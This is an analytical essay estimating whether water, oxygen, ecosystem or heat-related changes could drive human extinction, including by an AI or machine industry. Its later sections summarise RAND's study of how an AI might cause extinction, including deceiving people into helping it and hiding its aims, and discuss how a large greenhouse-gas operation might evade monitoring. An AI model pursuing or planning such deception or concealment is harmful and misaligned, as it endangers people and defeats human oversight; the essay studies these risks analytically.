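Many countries already use more water than they can sustain. FAO measures water stress by comparing withdrawals with renewable water, after setting aside what rivers and wetlands need. Water stress averages 18% worldwide, but it reaches 77% in southern Asia and 121% in northern Africa. About 733 million people live in countries where it exceeds 75%. A country can exceed 100% by pumping groundwater faster than rain refills it, but eventually the wells run dry or become too expensive to use.

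A January 2026 report from the United Nations University, covered in Down To Earth's *Water bankruptcy*, announced an era of "global water bankruptcy". It says that water use has outrun renewable supplies in many regions and has damaged rivers, lakes and aquifers beyond any realistic prospect of full recovery. Madani, who wrote the report, warns in Outlook Business' *World Faces ‘Water Bankruptcy’ Putting Billions at Risk, Says Report* that no one knows exactly when the whole system would collapse. More than half of the world's large lakes have lost water since the early 1990s. The World Bank's *World annual fresh water losses could supply 280 million people* (2025) attributes continuing losses to causes including worsening drought, poor pricing, deforestation and excessive irrigation.

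These losses are serious, but lakes and aquifers in different basins don't drain one another, so "the whole system" makes more sense as a description of the food trade. In Rural 21's *Dossier*, Madani argues that when water scarcity undermines farming in one region, the effects spread to others through markets and politics. Even rainy countries are at risk, since they import food grown with scarce water elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect wider hunger, but the argument doesn't apply to people who grow their own food with rain. Some researchers have proposed a planetary boundary for fresh water, which is meant to keep the water cycle near its past state, not to mark the point at which people run out.

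*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, by the biodiversity group EcoResilience Initiative, argues against a worldwide failure of fresh water. It says that only 2% of watersheds use 75% of their fresh water, that rain returns surface water every year, and that people could waste less water and recycle and desalinate far more. The first two points support its conclusion, but the third assumes working industry and enough money, which people might not have after a collapse.

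In Critch's story, automated companies keep growing and gradually use up the drinking water and farmland that people need. Industry now withdraws about 590 km³ of water a year. If that doubled just over six times, it would equal all the renewable fresh water in the world. Water use doesn't have to grow with output, and industrial withdrawals fell slightly between 2015 and 2022. Factories can also return much of their cooling water to the river or use seawater. But if companies took water regardless of who else needed it, irrigation would suffer long before drinking water ran out, because farmers need far more water than people drink.

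So irrigation failure could affect most countries through higher food prices, and a large part of humanity through lost harvests. It would not affect harvests on rain-fed land, which makes up about three-quarters of the world's cultivated area.

### How long the oxygen would last

Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, give the atmosphere's stock of oxygen in moles, a chemist's unit for counting molecules. Converted to weight, it comes to about 1.19 million billion tonnes. According to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The global oxygen budget and its future projection*, an adult uses about 1.17 kilograms a day, or 0.427 tonnes a year. If nothing replaced the oxygen and people were its only users, it would last

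1.19 million billion tonnes ÷ (8.2 billion people × 0.427 tonnes a year) ≈ 340,000 years.

People would suffocate before they used up all the oxygen in the air, but only after a very long time. At an altitude of 4,000 metres, where some people live permanently, the pressure of oxygen is about 39% lower than at sea level. Human breathing would take about 130,000 years to lower the oxygen pressure at sea level by that much.

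Other living things use oxygen too, but the total they could use is limited. Plants release oxygen as they build their tissues, and nearly all of it is used up again when those tissues are eaten or rot. Keeling and colleagues therefore reject the idea that forests and plankton are the planet's lungs. If all photosynthesis stopped, and all vegetation, soil and permafrost then decayed, oxygen would fall by only 1.2%, so people would starve long before they suffocated. Most of that material is already dead. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and their decay alone would lower oxygen by only about 0.1%.

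Burning fossil fuels could use somewhat more oxygen. The table compares these losses with the effect of moving uphill. It gives pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The pressure of oxygen in dry air at sea level is about 159 mmHg.

| Change | Fall in oxygen pressure | Equivalent climb from sea level |
|---|---|---|
| All vegetation, soil and permafrost decay | 1.9 mmHg (1.2%) | about 100 metres |
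| People burn all the fossil fuel they might ever extract | 2.5 mmHg (1.6%) | about 130 metres |
| Both | 4.4 mmHg (2.7%) | about 230 metres |
| Moving to 2,000 metres today | 34 mmHg (21%) | 2,000 metres |
| Moving to 4,000 metres today | 62 mmHg (39%) | 4,000 metres |

This makes the loss of oxygen in Critch's story hard to explain. Burning fossil fuels used about 38 billion tonnes of oxygen in 2015, and at that rate it would take about 31,000 years to use up all the oxygen in the atmosphere. If industry doubled ten times, this would fall to about 30 years, but the fuel would run out after about six months. The companies would then need some other material that reacts with oxygen, in quantities far greater than all the world's coal, oil and gas. A superintelligence taking the planet apart might expose enough rock to do this, but by then it would have many simpler ways to make the Earth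 uninhabitable.

*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* cites a model in which oxygen disappears within several thousand years. Keeling and colleagues reply that this model fits a curve to recent measurements and extends it without allowing for fossil fuels running out. Their own model, which adds up the known sources and uses of oxygen, reproduced the decline measured from 1991 to 2018 without special tuning.

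Huang and colleagues project only a small fall in oxygen, though they call the decline irreversible and say that human activity strongly threatens the stock. In their high-emissions scenario, oxygen falls from 20.946% of the air to 20.825% by 2100, which is like moving about 50 metres uphill and is broadly in line with Keeling's projections. Burning enough fuel to cause even these small losses would cause catastrophic warming, so heat would be a problem long before a lack of oxygen was.

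### Harm that leaves the air breathable

Air pollution kills several million people a year, mostly through heart and lung disease, but people in the most polluted cities still live for decades and have children. Smoke and dust in the lower atmosphere usually settle or wash out within days or weeks, so factories or fires on every continent would have to keep producing pollution to keep the world's air dirty. Even then, some remote places would probably still have clean air.

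Damage to the ozone layer could affect a much larger area. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a large loss would cause more skin cancer and eye disease and would damage crops and plankton. People can cover themselves or stay indoors at midday, but crops would stay exposed, so the main danger to survival would again be hunger. Sunlight makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, so the layer recovers over years or decades if whatever is destroying it stops.

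A gas that stays in the air for a long time can spread around the world within a year or two, so a change can spread everywhere more easily in air than in water. But changing the atmosphere takes a very large amount of gas, because the atmosphere weighs about five million billion tonnes. More than two centuries of burning fuel and clearing land raised carbon dioxide from about 277 parts per million to 410 by 2020, and people can still breathe the air without difficulty. Keeling and colleagues don't examine whether much higher levels would harm people directly, but the recent studies they mention on this question are about how indoor air affects thinking, not survival.

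## Whether damaged ecosystems collapse in a chain

Crops, water and air depend partly on living things elsewhere. Forests return moisture to the air, which later falls as rain on farms downwind. Insects pollinate orchards, and microbes turn dead plants into nutrients for new ones. If the loss of one ecosystem usually brought down the next, an AI system or an industry could cause worldwide ruin by seriously damaging a few places. Ecologists call this spreading failure a cascade. Such cascades would greatly strengthen the argument for extinction, because the main reason given so far to expect survivors is that people draw on many separate fields, rivers and fishing grounds.

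### How scientists set a planetary boundary

The best-known attempt to measure damage to the whole Earth system is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009. It covers nine processes that help keep the planet stable. For each process, researchers choose one or two measurable quantities, called control variables, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Their baseline is the Holocene, the period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. Each boundary is the level of a control variable at which they think the risk of large or lasting change starts to rise.

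They draw a high-risk line further out, beyond which they think severe and irreversible damage is a strong possibility. The zone of increasing risk lies between the boundary and the high-risk line, and it is often wide because nobody knows exactly where serious damage begins. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk line is 450.

The table shows all nine processes and their 13 control variables, with figures from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*. For forests, ocean acidification and ozone, a lower number is worse.

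| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| | Heating caused by people, watts per square metre | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| | Share of natural plant growth that people take | 10% | 20% | 30% |
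| Land system change | Share of original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Share of land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% |
| Nutrient flows | Phosphorus put on cropland, million tonnes a year | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
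| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (how easily shells form) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone overhead, Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | None set | Above 0% |

By this count, people had crossed seven of the nine boundaries in 2025, all except those for aerosols and ozone. The count was still seven in the institute's new edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, published in September 2026. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026), climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities are in the high-risk zone, while land, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Rockström says in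 Common Dreams' *‘The Diagnosis Is Unambiguous’* (2026) that pressure on all seven is at its highest recorded level.

### What it means to cross one

Crossing a planetary boundary is a little like having high blood pressure. A higher reading means a greater risk of a stroke, but it doesn't show whether or when the patient will have one. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) likewise explains that crossing a limit does not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe.

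Carbon dioxide passed the boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and the world's population has grown by about three billion since then. People can therefore live beyond a boundary for decades, so a count of crossed boundaries can't be used to forecast deaths. The present level may still be unsafe, because oceans and ice sheets take a long time to respond.

Crossing the planetary boundary for nitrogen has kept people alive. Farmers and fertiliser makers fix more than two and a half times the boundary of 62 million tonnes a year. The excess pollutes groundwater and creates dead zones at sea, but much of the world's harvest depends on this fertiliser, and a sudden cut to the boundary would probably cause a famine.

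The count can also change because researchers revise a boundary. Ocean acidification joined the list in 2025, after the Potsdam researchers used new estimates of the ocean's preindustrial state to raise that boundary from 2.75 to 2.86. A reading of 2.84 would have counted as safe under the earlier value. The ocean is becoming more acidic, but the crossing was partly due to the revised boundary. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries Interactive*, which charts the readings over time, includes a warning about this effect.

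Some scientists doubt that certain boundaries correspond to anything in nature. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) see no solid evidence that danger begins to rise at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They are even more doubtful about the extinction boundary, a loss of 0.001% of species a year, because they find it hard to imagine data that could show where such a threshold lies. Rockström, Will Steffen and others had already addressed this kind of objection in a 2015 update of the framework by distinguishing a boundary from a tipping point, the level at which a change starts to drive itself. They place the boundary well before any tipping point they think exists, and for some processes they do not claim to know of one.

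This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a guide to caution. It also means the framework can't support a claim about extinction, because its boundaries mark how far the planet may safely move from Holocene conditions, and people could survive in very different ones.

### Feedbacks and surprises

Kareiva and Carranza judge that six of the nine planetary boundaries, including those for biodiversity, land use and nutrients, are unlikely to involve existential risk, and that ozone is recovering. They treat the other three, climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification, as dangerous. In these three, damage comes long after its cause, the processes affect one another, and some of them contain positive feedbacks, in which a change causes more of the same change.

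People usually respond well to harm they can see. In 1952, a thick fog of coal smoke killed about 12,000 people in London, and Britain soon passed laws to clean up the air. That smog also did not make another more likely. The worst effects of warming, however, arrive decades after the emissions. Warming can also lead to more warming, because it can thaw frozen soil and dry out forests, which then release more carbon.

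A simple sum shows how much depends on the strength of a feedback. Suppose that one degree of warming causes a further *g* degrees through feedbacks, which cause a further *g*² degrees, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.2, one degree of warming becomes 1.25 degrees. If it is 0.5, one degree becomes two, and if it is 0.9, ten. The warming runs away only if *g* reaches 1, and then continues until something outside the calculation stops it. A long list of positive feedbacks therefore can't show that a runaway change is coming unless their combined strength is known. Kareiva and Carranza warn that the uncertainty grows when models include interactions between feedbacks.

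A large uncertainty is how much carbon land and oceans will continue to absorb. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimates that they have taken up more than half of human greenhouse gas emissions over the past 150 years, and sees signs that this capacity is weakening. If it disappeared, the same emissions would build up in the air more than twice as fast.

Kareiva and Carranza worry just as much about what they call "double whammies", in which two stresses combine to do unexpected damage. In India in 2012, a heat wave led people to run air conditioners and irrigation pumps at the same time, and the power grid failed. More than 600 million people lost electricity, which cut off the air conditioning they needed to cope with the heat. Kareiva and Carranza are most concerned about interactions that no scientist has noticed, because governments can't prevent them.

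That is a good reason to leave some probability for surprises, but ignorance alone doesn't make any particular outcome likely. Kareiva and Carranza use "existential" to mean the end of civilisation as we know it, "either regionally or globally". Human extinction is not their main subject, and they call the probability of an apocalypse "vanishingly small". Their examples of what climate change has already done, such as the Irish famine of the 1840s and the end of the Anasazi pueblo culture, are regional disasters with many survivors.

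### One driver among several

Kemp argues that nobody knows whether ecological damage could lead to human extinction, partly because of a lack of research. Neither the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change nor its counterpart for biodiversity directly addresses catastrophe, and Kemp finds no truly comprehensive scientific assessment by anyone else. Kemp still thinks the possibility should be taken seriously, because changes in climate probably played a central role in each of the Earth's five mass extinctions and appear to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states.

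Kemp does not expect ecological collapse to end humanity by itself, and illustrates this with a story. By 2075, the world has warmed by 4°C, and a hurricane strikes New York. NATO begins spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter ends the spraying, so when the skies clear, the Earth warms by 4.5°C within decades. A few billion survivors face this heat along with depleted fish stocks, new diseases from displaced wildlife and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. The last person on Earth dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

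In this scenario, ecological damage helps start the chain and later removes foods that survivors could have fallen back on, but war and disease cause many of the deaths. This fits ÓhÉigeartaigh's view that the most credible route to extinction is a first disaster that leaves people exposed to a second. Kemp calls the scenario speculative and does not estimate its probability. It requires a war, an escaped virus and a failure to rebuild within the same few decades, and all three would have to reach every refuge.

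Kemp adds that a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same conditions. The Maya city of Caracol, for example, showed few signs of trouble during one drought but fell into lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was already suffering from war and inequality.

Kemp considers a 2021 review by Richards, Lupton and Allwood perhaps the best study of such links so far. They used 41 studies to map how climate change can lead to food shortages, and how these can lead to societal collapse, which they measure by the number of people lost to conflict, death and emigration. Such a map can help identify feedbacks. For instance, hunger can cause conflict, and conflict can stop farmers from planting, which causes more hunger. But finding that one thing affects another doesn't establish how strong the effect is, or whether it would continue until nobody was left. The review also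 counts emigrants, who are still alive, towards collapse.

### The warnings of 2026

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) cites a warning that crossing several Earth system thresholds could lead to the rapid collapse of most ecosystems and compromise the biosphere's ability to support human life. The warning is cited to a 2011 article by Steffen and others, so it is not a new finding. The report's main historical example is the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth largest lake, which shrank by 90% after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate crops. The fishing industry collapsed, and dust from the dry lake bed made people ill. It was one of the worst environmental disasters of the century, but most of the harm stayed within the region.

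In April, Anglia Ruskin University and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries published a report on threats to the world's food system. According to the Independent's *Experts warn world food system could collapse without urgent action* (2026), the evidence includes poorer soils, scarcer water and falling yields. The report cites studies suggesting that a food crisis could lead to civil unrest in the United Kingdom within 10 to 50 years. Hugh Montgomery, a professor of intensive care medicine, went further and said he was worried about human survival now, not just for future generations.

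The same article mentions a British government assessment by intelligence officials. They treat ecosystem collapse as a realistic possibility and warn that it could set off global competition for food, mass migration to the UK and nuclear war in Asia. Here too, the worst outcome comes from what people do to one another. Both documents give governments good reason to protect ecosystems, but they are much weaker as evidence about extinction, since unrest, migration and even a regional nuclear war would leave billions of people alive.

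### How many species people need

The EcoResilience Initiative, which argued that fresh water would not fail worldwide, has also tried to estimate how many species humanity needs. It counts the species required for each of the basic services that ecosystems provide, such as pollination or the decay of waste, and arrives at between one and 20 species per service. It then multiplies the total by the number of biomes, which are broad types of habitat such as savanna or tundra. Its two totals imply the following sums:

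88 species × 85 biomes = 7,480 species

163 species × 500 biomes = 81,500 species

The group widens this range to between 5,000 and 100,000 species, which it describes as 0.01% to 1% of all species. Its own totals imply 8.7 million species, so 5,000 would be closer to 0.06%, but this error doesn't affect the argument. On this estimate, people could still survive in places around the globe if 99% of species disappeared.

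The group admits that it left out some services and didn't count the species that support the ones on its list, so the true number could be higher. The number could also be lower, because one species can provide several services or live in several biomes, and a salt lake doesn't need to provide everything a forest does. The group considers its estimate very low for keeping services going across the world but more than enough for a handful of people to survive. It concludes that ecological collapse is no serious threat to civilisation, but the species count is much better evidence against extinction than against the collapse of civilisation.

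More seriously, the estimate assumes that the right species survive. To illustrate how redundancy works, suppose that each region has 20 species able to provide a given service, that people there need ten such services, and that species go extinct at random. If a fraction *q* of all species disappears, the chance that a region loses all 20 species for a given service is *q*^20.

| Share of species lost | Chance that a given service fails | Chance that all ten services continue |
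|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | almost certain |
| 75% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 90% | 12% | 27% |
| 99% | 82% | about 1 in 25 million |

Spare species protect people very well until losses become extreme. Even after a 90% loss, about a quarter of regions would keep every ecosystem service, leaving plenty of places to live. After a 99% loss, probably none would. So the claim that people could do without 99% of species holds only if the survivors include the ones people need.

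Essential ecosystem services might survive the loss of many species, because common and widespread species provide a large share of them and are usually the last to disappear. Some services also have many possible providers. About 20,000 plant species host bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, and many other bacteria do this without a host. The EcoResilience Initiative adds that people would closely watch and manage the few species keeping them alive. However, similar species can share a weakness, so a single poison or disease could kill every species that provides a particular service. A species can also survive in numbers too small to be useful, so a count of surviving species doesn't show whether the service continues.

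Some emergency foods, such as protein from methane-eating bacteria, need very few species. The EcoResilience Initiative cites MELiSSA, a space-travel project to build a closed life-support system that uses about 25 larger species. But on a spacecraft, pumps, filters and trained engineers do the work of the other species, and survivors of a collapse might have none of these.

Kareiva and Carranza reach a similar position without the multiplication. They find it plausible that losing 90% of species would be apocalyptic, but note that nobody forecasts such a loss. They think the Earth might lose up to half its species, and can't see how this would end civilisation if the number of species in each place stayed about the same. That number often does stay level, because species arriving from elsewhere replace those that die out.

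### Losing vultures and pollinators

A few ecosystem services have failed on a large scale. One unusually well-documented case is the disposal of dead livestock by vultures in India. The birds had eaten most of the country's dead livestock, but in the 1990s farmers began giving their cattle a cheap painkiller that poisoned them. Within a few years, more than 90% of the vultures were gone. Carcasses rotted in fields and rivers, and packs of feral dogs grew. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimate that this caused about 500,000 additional human deaths between 2000 and 2005. India's population continued to grow throughout that period.

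The Independent's article says that pollinators underpin around three quarters of global crop production. This figure seems to come from a 2007 review by Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues, but there it refers to the number of crop types rather than the amount produced. About three quarters of the 115 leading food crops they examined benefit from animal pollination, and these crops provide only about 35% of the world's food by weight. Most of them would still produce some food without it.

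In 2009, Marcelo Aizen and colleagues calculated that total crop production would fall by between 3% and 8% if pollinators disappeared. The loss would be this small because wheat, rice and maize rely on wind or pollinate themselves. People could make up for a much larger loss by eating the grain now fed to animals.

People need more from food than calories. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that losing all pollinators would reduce the world's supply of fruit by 23%, vegetables by 16%, and nuts and seeds by 22%. They expected about 1.4 million more deaths a year, mainly from heart disease and other illnesses linked to poor diets. That is about one in 5,800 of the world's 8.2 billion people.

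These studies cover only crops. Nearly 90% of flowering plant species get some help from animal pollinators, so losing these pollinators would also affect forests, grasslands and the animals that feed there. But many trees live for a century or more, and many plants can spread without seeds, so this wider damage would take decades to appear. Meanwhile, people could pollinate some crops by hand, as workers already do in a few Chinese orchards. Losing all animal pollinators would do terrible and lasting harm, but it would not bring humanity close to extinction.

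### Whether one collapse causes the next

The EcoResilience Initiative searched for the worst documented cascades and found six. After starfish died off, the sea urchins they used to eat destroyed kelp forests. Where mountain lions disappeared, deer and other plant-eaters multiplied, stripped the vegetation and changed the course of streams. In New Zealand, people hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction and introduced mammals, and half of the plant-eating bird species died out. In one of the two Amazon cases, isolated patches of forest lose species for decades. In the other, clearing and warming dry out the forest until fire turns it into savanna. The sixth case, in the Florida Everglades, consists mostly of seawater moving inland.

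None of the six made neighbouring ecosystems collapse. The group also looked at places where volcanoes, mining or the herbicide Agent Orange had destroyed almost everything. It reports that the damage didn't spread and that the land tended to recover within 40 to 80 years.

The formula for feedbacks also applies to chains of collapse. If each ecosystem that collapses brings down an average of *r* others, and *r* is below 1, a first collapse leads to about 1/(1 − *r*) collapses in total. The six cases suggest that *r* has been small, but the search that found them was informal and could easily have missed others. Its author asks readers to send more examples.

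The past may also be a poor guide to *r* in a badly damaged world. After a volcano erupts, seeds and animals arrive from healthy land nearby. If that land is also in poor condition, recovery will be slower and the next failure more likely. The EcoResilience Initiative accepts that weakened ecosystems probably become more prone to cascades, but answers that the Netherlands has only about 15% of its original biodiversity left and shows no sign of ecological collapse. However, the Netherlands imports a great deal of food and animal feed, which a whole planet in the same condition could not do, and its weather depends on oceans and forests far beyond its borders.

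Kemp reads the research differently and reports early findings that abrupt changes in ecosystems often set off others. The two positions overlap, because the EcoResilience Initiative thinks most real cascades occur when the climate changes the physical conditions in several ecosystems at once.

Ecosystems can also fail together without one causing the next to fail. Common Dreams cites Potsdam Institute figures showing that heat severe enough to bleach coral struck about 84% of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025. The same warm water reached nearly all of the reefs, and the damage did not spread from one to another. A shared cause like this is more worrying as an extinction risk than a cascade, because even distant or isolated ecosystems are exposed to it. But it has to be worldwide from the start, so an agent could not produce it by damaging a few places and waiting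 for the damage to spread.

### How quickly ecosystems fail

At the top of the current range, the Earth loses 1,000 of every million species each year, or 0.1%. If that rate continued, half of all species would be gone in about 700 years, 90% in about 2,300 years and 99% in about 4,600 years. At the bottom of the range, each loss would take ten times as long. These are not predictions of when people would suffer, because the rate could rise and an ecosystem may stop working long before its last species dies. But present extinction rates are far too slow to starve humanity within a few years.

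Single ecosystems can fail much faster. A 2020 study by Gregory Cooper, Simon Willcock and John Dearing found that large ecosystems collapse more quickly for their size than small ones. Once past a tipping point, an ecosystem as big as the Amazon might collapse in about 50 years, and Caribbean coral reefs in about 15. That is fast for a forest that took millions of years to develop, but it still gives people time to move, change their crops and try to stop the damage.

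Soil degrades even more slowly. The EcoResilience Initiative says that half of the world's soil would last at least another 1,000 years, which implies that the other half might not. It says farmers can still grow crops on poor soil with fertiliser, irrigation and lime. This is true while industry is working, but survivors of a collapse would have to rely on older methods such as manure and crop rotation.

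An agent that wanted people dead quickly would therefore gain little from attacking ecosystems and waiting for the collapse to spread. People would have decades to notice the damage and respond. An engineered organism such as mirror bacteria could be an exception, because it might infect many species directly, without needing a cascade.

The side-effect versions of the argument don't depend on speed or a cascade. A system that covered the land with factories and solar panels would replace each ecosystem directly. People already take about 30% of the plant growth that the land would naturally produce. If machine industry took a similar share and then doubled it twice, it would need more than the land's total natural growth. Spare species and recovery from nearby land would not help against this expansion, because the survivors would have no land on which to spread.

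## Changes that could leave nowhere habitable

Famine, thirst and the loss of species affect some places much less than others, so they tend to leave some survivors. A large enough change in global temperature might kill everyone, as might an infection that most living things could not resist. Only a few proposed mechanisms would work on this scale.

### What RAND looked for

The most systematic search for such a mechanism is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all.

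They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might kill everyone using each of three dangers often described as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change). They did not ask whether an AI would want to do this, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

The team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, they could not irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

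The conclusion about disease was less clear. Many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. Vermeer's article calls disease a plausible extinction threat. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is more cautious and says that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out. The report also warns that an agent might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

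RAND concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as its objective and control physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because power stations and data centres would shut down as their staff died.

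The need to run without people is a serious obstacle for any AI that depends on human workers, as all of them do today. It is less clear that an AI would need to aim for extinction. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for the three the team studied. But AISafety.info's argument is about an industry that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, which none of RAND's three scenarios includes. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, also objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team ignored loss of control.

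### Very strong greenhouse gases

Deliberate heating was the only scenario that seriously threatened RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change would kill everyone, even if an AI made it worse, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Each year, the world makes more plastic than that, and people emit roughly a hundred times as much carbon dioxide.

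The report calls this "a true extinction threat", as The Sociable notes, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The gas would cause the same warming whoever made it. An AI might be able to organise an enormous chemical industry and hide its purpose.

Vermeer's article does not give the temperature at which the last refuge would become uninhabitable. People overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, because sweat no longer cools them. Wet-bulb temperature is measured with a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, so it takes account of humidity. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that about 12°C of global warming would push much of the land where people now live past this limit in the hottest weather. Coastal Antarctica would still be cool, since its yearly average is now around −10°C. Survivors there would have very little soil and months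 of winter darkness, so they would probably have to live mainly from the sea. To leave nowhere habitable, the gases would have to cause considerably more than 12°C of warming or destroy those last sources of food.

Hiding the gases would be hard. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples from remote monitoring stations to show that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. A few hundred million tonnes is more than ten thousand times as much. Scientists took several years to identify the earlier increase, so a very fast producer might produce much of that before anyone understood what was happening, but it would need factories and raw materials on a scale that people would notice.

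If people discovered the plan in time, they could close the factories and try to reflect some sunlight away from the Earth. They would have some time for this because the oceans take decades to warm fully. Both would require that people still have the power to act. If they did not, the heat would last for centuries even if the factories stopped and every machine broke down, because these gases stay in the air for so long.

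### Heat from using energy

Machines could also overheat the planet without releasing any greenhouse gases. Almost all the energy that a computer, a furnace or a lorry uses ends up as heat, which physicists call waste heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how long a technological species could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. They were mainly interested in life on other planets, but they used the Earth as their example.

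Waste heat has very little effect on the global climate today. People use about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power, which is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air heat the Earth by about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Energy use would have to grow about 600-fold to reach a tenth of the 122,000 TW of sunlight the Earth absorbs, but that would take only a little over nine doublings.

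A planet with an extra source of heat warms until it gives off as much energy as it receives. Because the energy it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, a small rise in temperature can balance a large amount of extra heat. If waste heat equals a fraction *w* of absorbed sunlight, the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) rises by

288 × [(1 + *w*)^(1/4) − 1] degrees.

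If absorbed sunlight changes by a tenth, the formula gives a temperature change of about 7°C. The answer is nearer 6°C if the calculation uses the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin, instead of the surface temperature.

Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably add to the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a detailed simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in the simulation, so it is a reasonable guide but may somewhat underestimate the warming.

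The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss. The times start from today's 20 TW.

| Warming | Possible result | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Worldwide loss of biodiversity | 9% | 9 | 630 | 210 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people | 18% | 10 | 700 | 240 | 10 |
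| 42°C | The planet begins to lose its water to space | 72% | 12 | 840 | 280 | 12 |

In a modelling study by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, species that lost their food or partner species died out too. Another possible change is a moist greenhouse, in which water vapour rises so high that sunlight breaks it apart and the hydrogen escapes to space. The oceans would take a very long time to disappear, but people could not live outdoors at an average temperature of 57°C.

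Energy use would have to double only twice to turn a planet with large uninhabitable areas into one that is too hot almost everywhere. At 3% annual growth, people would have less than 50 years to find a lasting refuge, and there would be none on the surface. If energy use doubled every year, they would have about two years. Unless something stopped it, exponential growth could therefore quickly turn a catastrophe into extinction.

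Even if machines became efficient enough to release a tenth as much heat for the same work, the dates in the 3% column would come only about 78 years later. This is why Balbi and Lingam consider their main result fairly robust. They find that, with growth of about 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth.

### Could energy use grow that much?

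According to figures in Balbi and Lingam, people used about 6,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022. That thirtyfold increase averages about 1.5% a year, or one doubling every 45 years. At the same rate, waste heat would reach a tenth of absorbed sunlight in a little over 400 years. People would have time to notice the problem and respond, and energy use need not keep growing for that long.

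A machine economy could in principle grow much faster. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, so no law of physics forbids an industry that doubles every year. But bacteria find nearly everything they need in the liquid around them, while factories need mines, power lines, transport and thousands of different parts. Solar power, the fastest-growing large source of energy, has doubled about every three years. If all energy use grew at that pace, it would reach a tenth of absorbed sunlight in 28 years, but builders would have to add about 300 times today's energy supply in the last three. If energy use doubled every year, they would have to add that much in one year.

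At 12,200 TW, the industry would take less than a year to burn all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract. The known uranium deposits, about eight million tonnes, would last a year or two even in ideal reactors that used all the uranium. Fusion could run for much longer on hydrogen from seawater, but no commercial power station uses fusion yet. So growth on this scale requires a new source of energy as well as machines that can copy themselves.

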